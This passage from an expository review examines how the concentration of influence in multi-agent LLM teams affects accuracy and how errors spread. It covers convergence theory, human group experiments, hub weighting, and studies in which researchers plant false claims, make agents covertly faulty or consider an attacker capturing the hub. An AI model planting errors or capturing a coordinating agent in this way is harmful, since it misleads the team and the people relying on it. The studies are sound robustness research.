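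Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, prove this condition for groups that follow the DeGroot model of repeated averaging and whose members start with independent, noisy signals about a true value. Everyone's opinion converges to the truth as the group grows if and only if the influence of the most influential member shrinks to zero. A star doesn't meet this condition when the agents' weights on their own opinions stay fixed, because the hub's share of influence then doesn't shrink as outer agents join. In the equal-weight star it stays at 0.385, so the variance of the group's answer never falls below 0.385² = 0.148 of a single agent's. Golub and Jackson also show that a prominent group, a small set of members to whose opinions the rest of the network gives a lot of weight, can prevent convergence to the truth.

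Quick agreement is not evidence that a group has found the truth. Jackson and Golub (2020), in a short version of the same paper, state that whether opinions reach the truth is unrelated to how quickly members approach consensus. In both stars, for example, the last remaining disagreements halve every round, yet the group's error variance is more than twice as large in the self-weighting star.

The condition assumes that everyone starts with a signal. *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (2016) points out that a network that would otherwise pool all the signals may lose many of them if some members start with no opinion. These members adopt the first opinions that reach them, so a signal gains weight if many uninformed members are close to the member who holds it.

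Suppose only the hub and one outer agent in the equal-weight star know anything about the question, and agents average only the opinions that exist. In the first round, the three uninformed agents copy the hub, while the hub and the informed outer agent each move to the midpoint of their two opinions. Once all five agree, the hub's original opinion has a weight of 0.73 in the shared answer, up from 0.385 when everyone starts with an opinion. Many teams of AI agents could be in this position, because a planner often reads material and gives the other agents only instructions based on it.

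Lack of independence is a more serious problem for AI agents. If their errors have a correlation of 0.4, the variance of the group's answer can't fall below 40% of a single agent's, even in a very large group where every agent has equal influence. Golub and Jackson's condition would then guarantee that the group agrees on the average of its members' initial beliefs, including any errors they all share.

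### Following the right agent on each question

So far, each agent's share of influence has been the same on every question. In the discussions that Bause and colleagues studied, shares varied from question to question. Concentration can then help in another way, because a group could follow the lawyer on legal questions and the doctor on medical ones.

Bause and colleagues worked out when such a group beats its best single member. They measure error with the Brier loss, which is the sum of the squared differences between the probability an agent gave each possible answer and the right value (1 for the correct answer, 0 for the others). The loss of a weighted average of opinions equals the weighted average of the agents' own losses minus the diversity of their opinions. Diversity is the weighted average squared distance between each agent's probabilities and the group's.

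Their theorem has three terms:

- The specialisation gain is how much lower the loss would be if the group could follow the most competent agent on every question, compared with following the best all-round agent throughout.
- The local diversity is the diversity of opinions on each question, averaged over questions. It counts in the group's favour because differing errors partly cancel.
- The routing regret is the extra loss that comes from giving weight to agents other than the most competent one on each question.

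The group beats the best single agent if the specialisation gain plus the local diversity exceeds the routing regret.

In a simple example, two agents, a lawyer and a doctor, answer two-choice questions, half of them legal and half medical. The lawyer gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 on legal questions and 0.5 on medical ones, and the doctor does the reverse. Each agent's Brier loss is 2 × 0.1² = 0.02 in its own field and 2 × 0.5² = 0.50 outside it. Either agent alone has an average loss of 0.26, and always following the specialist would reduce this to 0.02, so the specialisation gain is 0.24.

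| Influence shares on each question | Local diversity | Routing regret | Group's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 for the specialist | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 each | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| 0.8 for the other agent | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.35 |

The first and last rows have the same Herfindahl index, 0.68, but one group does much better than a group with equal shares and the other does much worse. In this example, a group that gives one agent 80% of the influence on every question does better than one with equal shares if that agent is the specialist on more than 60% of questions.

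The theorem is a rearrangement of the formula for the loss, so the mathematics is hard to dispute. It is difficult to apply, though, because a group doesn't know which member is the most competent on a given question and must rely on signals such as confidence. A second theorem compares the group with a fixed weighted average of the same opinions. The group does better than the average if its gain from trusting more competent agents exceeds the diversity it loses by moving away from the fixed weights. Concentrating influence therefore reduces the benefit of diversity even when the group favours the right agent.

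Bause and colleagues also construct a case in which all but one of the agents favour the same wrong answer, while the remaining agent knows the right one and is the most confident. An equal average of their opinions can pick the wrong answer, but following the most confident agent gives the right one. If the two sides' confidence levels were swapped, following the most confident agent would give the wrong answer.

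The measured benefits of discussion were small. Bause and colleagues tested three language models with four kinds of instructions, which gave twelve comparisons on each of three sets of questions. On MMLU-Pro, the general-knowledge test, discussion was more accurate than a plain average of the initial opinions in all twelve comparisons, by a mean of about two percentage points, and more accurate than the best fixed weights in eleven. On the other two sets, which tested social bias and common sense, it beat the fixed weights in only six of 24 comparisons, and many of the differences were within the margin of error.

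The fixed weights had an advantage because the researchers chose them using the correct answers to the same questions. However, the gains on MMLU-Pro may not come from shifting influence to the right agent. The agents exchanged written reasons, so an agent could spot a flaw in its own calculation after reading another's. Reweighting the initial opinions can't describe that kind of correction.

### What experiments on people found

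Researchers have studied centralised groups of people since the late 1940s. Alex Bavelas, a psychologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed restricting who could write to whom in a small group and observing how the group performed. His student Harold Leavitt ran the best-known experiment and published it in 1951 as *Some Effects of Certain Communication Patterns on Group Performance*.

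Leavitt divided 100 students into 20 groups of five. The members sat behind partitions and could pass written notes only along the links of their group's network, which was a star (he called it a wheel), a chain, a Y or a circle. Each member had a card with five of six possible symbols, and the group had to find the one symbol that appeared on all five cards. Each group played 15 rounds with different cards. Groups in a star soon settled into a routine in which the outer members sent their information to the hub and the hub sent back the answer. Over the last eight rounds, groups in a star averaged 0.6 errors and groups in a circle averaged 7.6, but members of the circle groups enjoyed the work more.

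The task suited a hub, since anyone who had seen all five cards could see the answer. Marvin Shaw's 1964 review, *Communication Networks*, counted the published comparisons between centralised and decentralised groups, separating simple tasks like Leavitt's from complex ones such as arithmetic and discussion problems.

| Result of the comparison | Simple tasks | Complex tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Centralised group was faster | 14 | 0 |
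| Decentralised group was faster | 4 | 18 |
| Centralised group made more errors | 0 | 6 |
| Decentralised group made more errors | 9 | 1 |
| No difference in errors | 1 | 3 |

Shaw attributed the reversal mainly to "saturation". On complex tasks, the person at the centre had to handle more messages and decisions than one person could manage, while the others waited. Counting results this way ignores the size of the differences and the number of participants, but 18 to 0 is hard to dismiss.

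These experiments restricted communication but didn't measure influence on the answer. Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola came much closer to measuring it in *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017). They recruited 1,360 people online and placed them in groups of 40 to estimate quantities, such as the number of sweets in a photograph. Participants answered once alone and then revised their estimates twice. Before each revision, participants in the decentralised and centralised groups saw the average estimate of their neighbours, while those in the control groups saw no one else's estimates.

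In the decentralised groups, where everyone had the same number of neighbours, the average estimate became more accurate because people whose first estimates were more accurate revised them less and so moved the others' estimates towards the truth. Fixed equal weights would have left the average unchanged. In the centralised groups, the average moved towards the best-connected person's estimate, so it improved if that estimate lay in the direction of the truth and worsened otherwise. One would expect this from the variance formula and Bause and colleagues' theorem, since the central person's position gave them influence regardless of their accuracy.

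Evidence from workplaces is less clear. *Why and When Hierarchy Impacts Team Effectiveness* (2018), a meta-analysis by Lindred Greer and colleagues, combined 54 studies covering 13,914 teams. Teams with more hierarchy performed slightly worse, with an average correlation of −0.08, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation in performance. The harm was linked to conflict within teams, and it was greater where membership changed often or members had very different skills. The effect of hierarchy was more favorable when the task was ambiguous. Greer and colleagues also expected hierarchy to help on complex and interdependent tasks, but the results didn't support this.

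### What carries over to AI agents

The variance formula applies to both people and AI agents because it depends only on shares and errors, but how strongly the errors are correlated probably differs. Kohli estimated that ten human annotators supplied 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the same three sets of sentences, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. The human figure is somewhat too high because Kohli drew the ten labels for each question at random from its pool, which removes any tendency of particular people to make the same mistakes.

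Taken at face value, these estimates imply a correlation of about 0.1 between people's errors. Moving from equal shares to the self-weighting star would then double the variance of a human group's error. For agents with a correlation of 0.4, the same move raises the variance by 38%. Uneven influence therefore probably wastes less information in a group of similar AI agents than in a group of people, mostly because the agents have less independent information to begin with.

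In Becker, Brackbill and Centola's study, decentralised groups improved because accurate people changed their answers less. AI agents may behave similarly, since confident agents also switch less often and competent ones tend to have more influence. But the link between confidence and competence depends on the model and the question. When confident agents are not more competent, there is no obvious reason for discussion in a decentralised group to improve on a vote.

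Shaw's results on speed probably apply less well to AI agents. A language model can read forty messages in seconds, so the outer agents needn't wait long for the hub. The hub can still lose a detail when it condenses those messages into one instruction, and more details matter in a complex task. Nobody has shown that this loss produces the same reversal between simple and complex tasks among AI agents.

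We have even less reason to apply the −0.08 from workplaces to AI agents. Greer and colleagues trace it largely to conflict, such as disputes over status. Agents that follow a coordinator's instructions without competing for rank would not have this problem. But they could also fail to object when the coordinator is wrong, which is one way conflict protects a group.

### How much weight a hub should give itself

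In *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Han, Tan and colleagues (2026) varied how strongly a hub of AI agents favours its own view. Groups of seven agents checked 448 claims that the fact-checking site Snopes had rated true or false between January and June 2025. The agents ran on GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, older models whose training data ended before the claims appeared.

In the star, each of the six outer agents judged a claim and stated its confidence between 0 and 1. The hub read their reports and did the same. A formula then combined the seven judgements into the group's answer:

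score = [αp₀y₀ + (1 − α) Σ pⱼyⱼ] / [αp₀ + (1 − α) Σ pⱼ]

Here y is 1 if an agent judges the claim false and 0 if it judges the claim true, and p is the agent's confidence. The subscript 0 marks the hub, and the sums run over the outer agents. The group declares the claim false if the score is at least 0.5.

The hub's own judgement gets more weight as α rises, from none at 0 to all of it at 1. But α is not the hub's influence share, because the formula multiplies 1 − α by the sum of the six other judgements instead of their average. If all seven agents are equally confident, the hub's share is α/[α + 6(1 − α)]. All seven agents then have equal shares when α is 0.5, and the hub has a third when α is 0.75.

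| α | Hub's share in the formula | Effective number of agents | Accuracy, GPT-3.5 | Accuracy, GPT-4o | Accuracy, Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 6.6 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 7.0 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 5.4 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

In Han and colleagues' results, accuracy peaks at α = 0.75 and falls at 1 for all three models, although they write that it rises steadily with α. The best setting gave the hub moderate influence, a third of the total. Its judgement then counts as much as those of three outer agents, so it prevails unless at least five of the six disagree with it. This weighting makes sense if the hub is somewhat more accurate than the others, which is plausible because it has read their reports.

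The shares are also harder to interpret because the hub reads the reports before it judges. The outer agents can therefore influence it even when α is 1 and the formula gives them no weight. At that setting, the hub's accuracy with GPT-3.5 was 0.75, compared with 0.64 when the model judged the claims alone. Reading the reports may account for much of this gain, although the instructions also differed.

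A more serious problem is that the outer agents' accuracy also changed. They judged each claim before the hub did and without seeing any other agent's answer, so α shouldn't have affected them. Yet between α = 0 and α = 0.75 their accuracy rose from 0.62 to 0.70 with GPT-3.5, from 0.65 to 0.77 with GPT-4o and from 0.62 to 0.80 with Llama 3.3. The hub's accuracy rose by 13 or 14 points over the same range. Either the outer agents revised their answers in a way the paper doesn't describe, or something besides α differed between the settings. The peak at 0.75 is therefore weak evidence that any particular share is best.

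In another test, the group was more accurate when the hub was a more capable model. One branch of agents ran on GPT-4o and another on GPT-3.5, with α fixed at 0.75. The group was right 82% of the time with GPT-4o as the hub and 77% with GPT-3.5. In the same test with two Llama models, it was right 80% of the time with the larger model as the hub and 76% with the smaller. The hub also agreed more often with the branch that ran on its own model, which Han and colleagues interpret as a bias towards familiar reasoning. However, copies of one model often make the same errors, so the same pattern could appear even if the hub ignored the branches' reports.

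Han and colleagues also tested groups without a hub, whose agents exchanged judgements for up to ten rounds. At α = 0.75, fully connected and star groups scored 0.78 and 0.80 respectively with GPT-3.5, 0.85 and 0.82 with GPT-4o, and 0.83 and 0.80 with Llama 3.3. The differences are small, and the star did better only with GPT-3.5. In one fully connected group, four of the seven agents correctly rejected the claim that spiders run towards people for protection when they sense danger. The other three suggested that a spider might head for the nearest large object as cover. By the third round all seven had accepted the claim, and each was more confident than at the start.

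## Errors that start with an ordinary agent

The variance formula scales an ordinary agent's error by its influence share. A false statement doesn't scale this way, because an agent that reads it usually either accepts it or doesn't, and one that accepts it can repeat it as confidently as the agent that made it up.

### One false statement in three networks

Suppose a coder who is not the hub of the five-agent software team writes that a payment function returns prices in dollars, when it returns them in cents.

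In a one-way chain where this coder comes second, only the third coder reads the claim directly. If the third coder checks the function, the error stops there. If it builds on the claim instead, the fourth agent receives code that already assumes dollars and may never see the original claim.

In a star network, only the hub reads the claim. It can stop the error there or pass it to the three remaining agents, which would then receive it from the agent that instructs them.

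In a fully connected team, all four other agents read the claim at once. Each can catch it, or accept it and repeat it. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) describes how an unsupported claim can then gain credibility because agents treat repetition by others as evidence that it is correct.

For a rough comparison, assume that an agent has a 50% chance of accepting the claim each time a different agent sends it, and that every agent that accepts the claim sends it once along each of its links.

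| Topology | First readers | Chance that no other agent accepts the claim | Average number of other agents that accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way chain, from the second agent | 1 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Star, from an outer agent | 1 (the hub) | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| Fully connected | 4 | 0.06 | 3.41 |

The star's result depends on how often its hub accepts false claims. If the other agents still accept half, the average falls to 0.25 agents when the hub accepts only 10% and rises to 2.25 when it accepts 90%.

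The fully connected team does badly here because the calculation assumes that agents who reject a claim don't tell the others. If a single objection convinced everyone, the claim would survive only if all four readers accepted it, which would happen 6% of the time. That chance would be higher if the agents ran on similar models and missed the same errors. An outer agent in the star could object too, but it would have to convince a hub that had already accepted the claim. Many links can therefore spread an error or expose it, depending on whether agents voice objections and whether the others are persuaded by them.

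*Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) found a similar pattern in a collection of labelled failures. Pipelines had disproportionately many failures in which agents withheld information or ignored what they received. In centralised systems, faulty verification was overrepresented, which the paper attributes to the hub's standard for a good result drifting away from its workers' standard. The systems may differ in more than their topology, so topology may not be the only cause.

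### How agents respond to a false claim

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model how a false claim spreads. The probability sᵢ that agent i has adopted the claim changes each round as follows:

sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t))[1 − Π(1 − βsⱼ(t))]

The product runs over the agents whose messages agent i reads. β is the probability that a message from an agent that has adopted the claim leads its reader to adopt it, and δ is the rate at which agents drop the claim after adopting it. An agent has adopted the claim if its output states or depends on the claim. Mentioning the claim to reject it doesn't count.

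While few agents have adopted the claim, it spreads if βρ(A) > δ, where ρ(A) is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of links. For five agents with two-way links, ρ(A) is 1.73 in a chain, 2 in a star and 4 in a fully connected team. In a one-way chain it is 0, so the criterion never predicts growth, even though the claim can reach the last agent.

Xie and colleagues fitted the model to recorded runs in which they had planted a false claim.

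| Topology | β | δ | Final adoption in the fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 0.67 | 0.000 | 100% |
| Chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Decentralised mesh | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

Agents in the mesh were the least likely to be persuaded by any one message, but they received messages from more agents. The values of δ are more worrying because they imply that agents almost never dropped a false claim after adopting it.

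Where the claim started also mattered. In LangGraph, a framework for building agent systems, Xie and colleagues report a spread of only 9.7% for a claim planted at an outer agent, compared with 100% for one planted at the hub. The model can't explain this difference with one β for all links. With the star's fitted values, a claim from an outer agent would reach about 86% of a five-agent team within three rounds. The LangGraph hub probably rejected claims from outer agents far more often than the outer agents rejected claims from the hub.

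Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, tested whether such differences between agents predict how far an error spreads. They ran the same questions with and without a planted error, and a separate language model scored how much each agent's input and output changed. They used these scores to estimate each agent's response to an error, then combined the estimates along the workflow. For example, if three agents in a chain pass on 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9 of an error, about 0.16 of it remains at the end.

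The experiments covered six workflows and three Qwen models. The predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured spread, compared with 0.47 for a direct regression that didn't combine the agents' responses. One careful agent on an error's path can therefore make a large difference. But "spread" here means how much the final text changed, not whether the answer became wrong.

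Yu and colleagues also used their measurements to choose which agent should receive retrieved documents. Giving the documents to the chosen agent raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points compared with no retrieval and used 16% more tokens. Some of that gain may come from the documents themselves rather than from the choice of agent.

### Faulty agents in working teams

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, ran an early comparison of how different structures cope with an unreliable member. They made one agent faulty at a time, without telling the others, in two ways:

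- AutoTransform rewrites the agent's instructions so that it still does its job but introduces errors that are hard to notice.
- AutoInject leaves the agent alone and changes its messages. By default, it replaces 20% of the lines or sentences in every message with wrong ones.

The tests used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o on four tasks: 164 programming problems, 50 arithmetic questions with hidden traps, 100 sentences to translate, and 80 comparisons of two chatbots' answers. All scores were on a scale from 0 to 100. The faulty agent was always one that did the work, never the one that delivered the final result.

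| Structure | Systems | Faulty agent | Average drop in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | MAD, AgentVerse | a debater, a solver | 5.5 |
| Flat | Camel, SPP | an assistant, a programmer | 10.5 |
| Linear | MetaGPT, Self-collaboration | a coder in each | 23.7 |

Huang and colleagues credit the hierarchical systems' resilience to a higher-level agent that sees several answers to the same subtask. In MAD, two debaters answer the same question and a judge decides, so the judge always has another answer to compare with a faulty debater's. In Self-collaboration, an analyst, a coder and a tester work in sequence, and the tester sees only one program.

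This explanation depends on redundancy as much as on central influence. The judge can recover from a debater's error because another debater has also answered. Separating the two effects would require giving the judge only one answer, or giving the tester programs from two coders.

The six systems also differ in their instructions, number of agents and tasks. Both hierarchical systems did all four tasks, but Self-collaboration and SPP did only programming, where errors lowered performance the most (by an average of 22.6 points, compared with 9.9 for arithmetic, 5.4 for evaluation and 4.7 for translation). Depending on how the averages were calculated, the difference in tasks could exaggerate the drops for the linear and flat structures. The paper's conclusion also gives drops of 12.1% and 9.2% for the hierarchical systems, which don't match the 5.5 in its results.

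#### Better checks without a new hub

The repairs that Huang and colleagues tested are stronger evidence that checking matters. The "Challenger" adds a sentence or more to every agent's instructions, telling it to question the messages it receives. The "Inspector" is an extra agent that reads all messages and corrects errors. These are Self-collaboration's scores on the programming problems:

| Repair | No faulty agent | AutoTransform | AutoInject |
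|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 43.3 | 40.9 |
| Challenger | 74.6 | 70.7 | 72.0 |
| Inspector | 76.4 | 74.4 | 67.7 |
| Both | 76.8 | 75.0 | 73.8 |

The Challenger recovered most of the loss without adding an agent. The linear structure was therefore weak largely because its agents accepted what they received, and fixing that didn't require giving one of them more influence.

Errors also did less harm when they were easy to notice. In three of the six systems, scores rose when the share of wrong lines in a message increased from 40% to 60%, because the other agents began to ask for corrections. In one Camel run, an agent noticed a planted bug and asked for a fix, and the new version also corrected an existing bug. But agents could overlook a bug if a comment in the code falsely marked it as fixed.

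A team can also limit the damage by not depending on any one member's work. In *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026), agents search for answers and publish what they find for others to build on, but nobody assigns them subtasks. Seven working agents scored 19.4% with or without an eighth that failed at every step. The failing agent published nothing, so this shows that the group can tolerate missing work, but it doesn't test the harder case of an agent that publishes false findings.

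### Central coordination and error amplification

Kim and colleagues tested a single agent and four kinds of team. In the independent team, the agents work separately. In the centralised team, an orchestrator checks the other agents' work. In the decentralised team, all the agents debate until they reach a consensus. The hybrid team has an orchestrator, but the other agents also send each other some messages directly.

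Their error amplification figures of 17.2 and 4.4 are trace-level measures of extra work, estimated from the logs. Task-level error amplification is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's. The ratios in the next table are task-level and use average failure rates.

| Arrangement | Trace-level amplification | Average success | Failure rate relative to a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
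| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |
| Centralised | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |

The 17.2 figure can't mean that independent teams failed 17 times as often as the single agent. The single agent failed 53.4% of the time, so a team that failed every task would fail only 1.87 times as often. The paper's task-level range for this ratio, about 1.1 to 1.3, is also higher than its average success rates imply for three of the four teams.

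*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a simple model of why a checking hub could help. If n agents each get their subtask wrong with probability p, and any error ruins the result, the team fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most np. A hub that catches a fraction d of the errors reduces p to p(1 − d). For four agents that each fail 10% of the time, the team's failure rate is 34% without checks and 11% if the hub catches 70% of errors. In this model, the hub helps only by catching errors, and its share of influence has no effect.

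#### What the comparison isolates

Comparing independent and centralised teams doesn't isolate the effect of influence, because the centralised team also checks its work, divides tasks differently and exchanges messages over several rounds, while agents in the independent team exchange none. Kim and colleagues didn't measure influence shares in either team.

Centralised and decentralised teams are a closer match, because both check their work and they exchange about the same number of messages per turn (0.39 and 0.41). Centralised teams had somewhat fewer contradictions (9.1% compared with 11.5%) and left out established facts less often (8.3% compared with 11.2%). The rate of numerical errors was 18.3% for both. A hub may therefore catch a few more errors than debating peers do, but centralised teams still completed slightly fewer tasks on average.

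Which team did better depended on the task:

| Task | Single agent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | 60.9% |
| Web research | 31.8% | about 32% | 34.7% |
| Office work with many tools | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 50.6% | 49.4% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 33.2% |

Financial analysis divides into parts, such as regulatory news and company filings, that agents can study separately. In Minecraft, each step depends on the one before, and agents used their limited text allowance to coordinate work that one agent could do in three turns. These differences between tasks are much larger than those between centralised and decentralised teams.

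In the web research tests, Kim and colleagues also mixed stronger and weaker models from the same company. For models from all three companies, centralised teams did better with strong workers than with a strong orchestrator. At least on this task, preventing ordinary agents' errors seems to have helped more than having a better hub to catch them.

#### Predicting which team will do best

Kim and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts success from the model's general ability, the number of tools and agents, a single agent's score on the task, and coordination measures such as error amplification. The regression explained 37% of the variation in success among configurations left out of the fitting, and it picked the best arrangement for 87% of them, compared with 20% for random choice. The best-supported pattern was that extra agents tend to stop helping once a single agent succeeds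 on more than about 45% of tasks.

The regression provides little evidence about error amplification, which had no significant effect of its own. A version with only the model's ability and the numbers of tools and agents explained 36% of the variation, almost as much as the full regression. Each coordination measure also has only one value per arrangement, and five arrangements are too few to separate the effects of five measures.

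### Errors that spread without a hub

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* reports an experiment in which early choices influenced later ones, although no agent was in charge. The experiment follows the 2006 Music Lab study, in which people chose among unfamiliar songs and some could see how often others had downloaded each one.

The researchers tested 13 language models separately. Each agent saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, chose four, read their lyrics and decided whether to recommend each one. The agents acted one after another and never exchanged messages. For each model, the researchers created 17 separate "worlds":

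- one independent world, where 1,440 agents saw no information about others' choices;
- eight weak-influence worlds of 720 agents, where each title appeared with the number of recommendations so far;
- eight strong-influence worlds of 720 agents, where the titles also appeared in order of popularity.

All worlds began with no recommendations, and the eight worlds of each kind were set up alike, so large differences between them would show that the outcome depended on chance early choices. The researchers measured this unpredictability as the average difference in a song's share of recommendations between two worlds. It was close to zero when agents could not see the recommendation counts and rose in every model when they could. Models that don't reason step by step before answering were more than twice as unpredictable as the people in Music Lab, and reasoning models were on average slightly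 more unpredictable than people.

The researchers also compared two predictors of a song's popularity in the strong-influence worlds. One was its share of the first 30 agents' recommendations, which they correlated with its share among all later agents. The other was its popularity in the independent world.

| Population | Correlation with first 30 agents' choices | Correlation with independent popularity |
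|---|---|---|
| People (Music Lab) | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Reasoning models | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| Other models | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.00 | 0.12 |

The first 30 agents make up only 4% of the agents in a world. Some of the correlation between their choices and later ones must come from shared taste, since all the agents in a world ran on the same model. But taste explains little for Gemma 3 4B, whose agents chose quite different songs when they could see the counts. In such a world, a few early agents probably had much of the influence simply because they acted first. The researchers didn't test this by changing individual agents' choices.

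People's choices tended to correct themselves. In 15 of the 16 Music Lab worlds with social influence, songs' popularity was closer to their popularity among people who chose independently in the second half of the experiment than in the first. With language models, popularity moved closer in some worlds and further away in others, and the average change under strong influence was close to zero. The models' choices might still have corrected themselves in a longer run.

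The average Gini coefficient rose from 0.446 in the independent worlds to 0.706 under weak influence and 0.794 under strong influence. This coefficient measures inequality among songs, not agents, so the rise shows only that a few songs became dominant.

More capable models were less prone to herding. Under strong influence, the rank correlation between a model's score on a general intelligence index and how far its choices departed from the independent ones was −0.85. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, claims instead that larger models form stronger cascades and correct fewer errors because their arguments are more persuasive. Both could be right, since the agents choosing songs saw only popularity counts, and a model that resists those might still be persuaded by a well-written argument.

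A recommendation also can't be wrong in the way a claim about dollars and cents can. The experiment measured departure from independent judgement instead of error, and its agents had no reason to check earlier choices and no way to object to them. A coding team whose members can run the payment function has a way to correct itself that these agents lacked.

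## Failure or capture of the most influential agent

When a hub goes wrong, its error reaches the rest of the group directly. The damage depends on how much of the result the hub determines, which is easy to calculate in a linear model. In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, for example, an error of size 1 in one agent's original opinion moves the group's average final opinion by that agent's influence share.

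### The average fault and the worst one

Suppose the five agents are estimating how long a software project will take, and one starts with an estimate 10 hours too high. If no agent is stubborn, the hub has 38% of the influence in the equal-weight star and 71% in the self-weighting star. In the self-weighting star, the group's estimate therefore rises by 7.1 hours if the mistaken agent is the hub and by 0.7 hours if it is an outer agent.

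If every agent is equally likely to make the error, the average rise is 10 hours times the average share of influence. The average share among n agents is always 1/n, so the average rise in any group of five is 2 hours, no matter how concentrated the influence is, but the worst case depends on the largest share.

| Effect of one 10-hour error | Equal shares | Equal-weight star | Self-weighting star |
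|---|---|---|---|
| Average shift | 2.0 hours | 2.0 hours | 2.0 hours |
| Largest shift | 2.0 hours | 3.8 hours | 7.1 hours |
| Chance of a shift above 1 hour | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| Chance of a shift above 3 hours | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Chance of a shift above 5 hours | 0% | 0% | 20% |

Concentrating influence makes most faults nearly harmless and a few very damaging. Whether this makes the team more reliable depends on how much error it can tolerate. If it can tolerate an error of 5 hours, only the self-weighting star ever misses its schedule. If it can tolerate only 1 hour, the self-weighting star is the safest of the three networks, because four of its five agents can't move the estimate that far.

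The average shift stays at 1/n of the error only if faults strike all agents equally often. A hub reads and writes more messages, so it has more chances to make a mistake or come across hostile text. If an agent's chance of failing is proportional to its influence share, the average shift is the size of the error times the Herfindahl index. That is 2.4 hours in the equal-weight star, where the index is 0.243, and 5.3 hours in the self-weighting star, where it is 0.531. An attacker who can choose any agent will choose the hub, so attacks will usually cause the worst-case shift.

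Real agents depart from this model in several ways. An agent's share can change when it fails or is captured. An outer agent in a star can more than double its share by becoming much more stubborn than the others, so a share measured in ordinary runs can greatly understate what a captured agent could do. The effect also need not grow in proportion to the error, since a team may accept an estimate that is 10 hours too high but reject one that is 1,000 hours too high. Finally, the model covers only wrong opinions, but an agent can also stop responding.

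### Losing an agent

When an agent stops responding, the network also loses that agent's connections. Network researchers study this by deleting points from a graph, either at random or starting with the best connected, and measuring the largest group that can still communicate. Réka Albert, Hawoong Jeong and Albert-László Barabási published the classic comparison of the two methods, *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, in 2000. Networks in which a few points have most of the links tend to survive random deletions but break up quickly when those points are deleted first.

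The same contrast appears in the five-agent teams when one agent fails.

| Topology | Largest connected group among the other four, on average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 3.2 | 2 |
| Star | 3.4 | 1 |
| Tree | 3.4 | 2 |
| Fully connected | 4 | 4 |

A random failure in a star network usually hits an outer agent, so on average the star stays slightly better connected than the chain. But its worst case is the most severe, because losing the hub cuts off all the remaining agents from each other.

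*Emergence of Fragility in LLM-based Social Networks* applies this test to Moltbook. Its graph has nearly 40,000 agents and a link wherever one agent commented on another's post. The next table gives the size of the largest connected group after each deletion, as a percentage of its original size.

| Which agents are deleted | 1% deleted | 5% deleted | 10% deleted | 20% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
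| Random agents | 99% | 94% | 86% | 78% |
| The most commented on | 98% | 73% | 64% | 49% |
| The most active commenters | 75% | 59% | 45% | 15% |

Deleting 5% of the agents at random leaves the connected group at 94% of its original size. The maximum possible is 95%, so nearly every surviving agent is still connected. Deleting the most active 5% leaves the group at 59%, which cuts off more than a third of the survivors.

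Losing the most active agents does more damage than losing the most popular ones, probably because activity on Moltbook is very uneven. The median agent wrote one comment, while one agent wrote more than 120,000. Many quiet agents may belong to the network only because a prolific commenter once replied to them, so they drop out when that commenter is lost.

These figures measure connectivity, which may have little to do with success at any task here. The test counts all links equally, even those that rest on a single comment, and ignores who wrote to whom. Li, Li and Zhou found that commenting on a post had no average effect on what the commenter wrote later, so many of the lost links may have carried no influence. In a working team, the test could instead understate the damage from losing an agent. If a fully connected software team loses its only tester, the other agents can all still communicate,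 but nobody checks the program.

### Lost and damaged messages

In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured task success when they disrupted messages rather than whole agents. They did this in more than 29,000 runs on 100 tasks, including online shopping, website administration, software repair and office work. Some messages never arrived, while others arrived late, incomplete, out of date or altered.

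They compared three workflows:

- In the sequential workflow, a planner instructs a worker, the worker sends its evidence to a verifier, and the verifier reports to an agent that makes the final decision.
- In the hierarchical workflow, a supervisor instructs the worker, receives its evidence, checks it and decides.
- The flat workflow is the sequential one with an additional direct link, which carries a copy of the worker's evidence to the deciding agent.

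Zhou and colleagues separated the effect of a fault from ordinary failure by looking at faulted runs whose fault-free counterpart had succeeded. In the sequential and hierarchical workflows, 96.5% to 97.2% of these runs failed, depending on the language model. In the flat workflow, 36.8% to 61.6% failed.

The sequential and hierarchical workflows did equally badly, although Huang and colleagues had found hierarchies to be the most resilient to a faulty worker. In those hierarchies, the higher-level agent could compare several answers, whereas the supervisor here receives evidence from one worker over a single link.

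#### Redundancy or low concentration?

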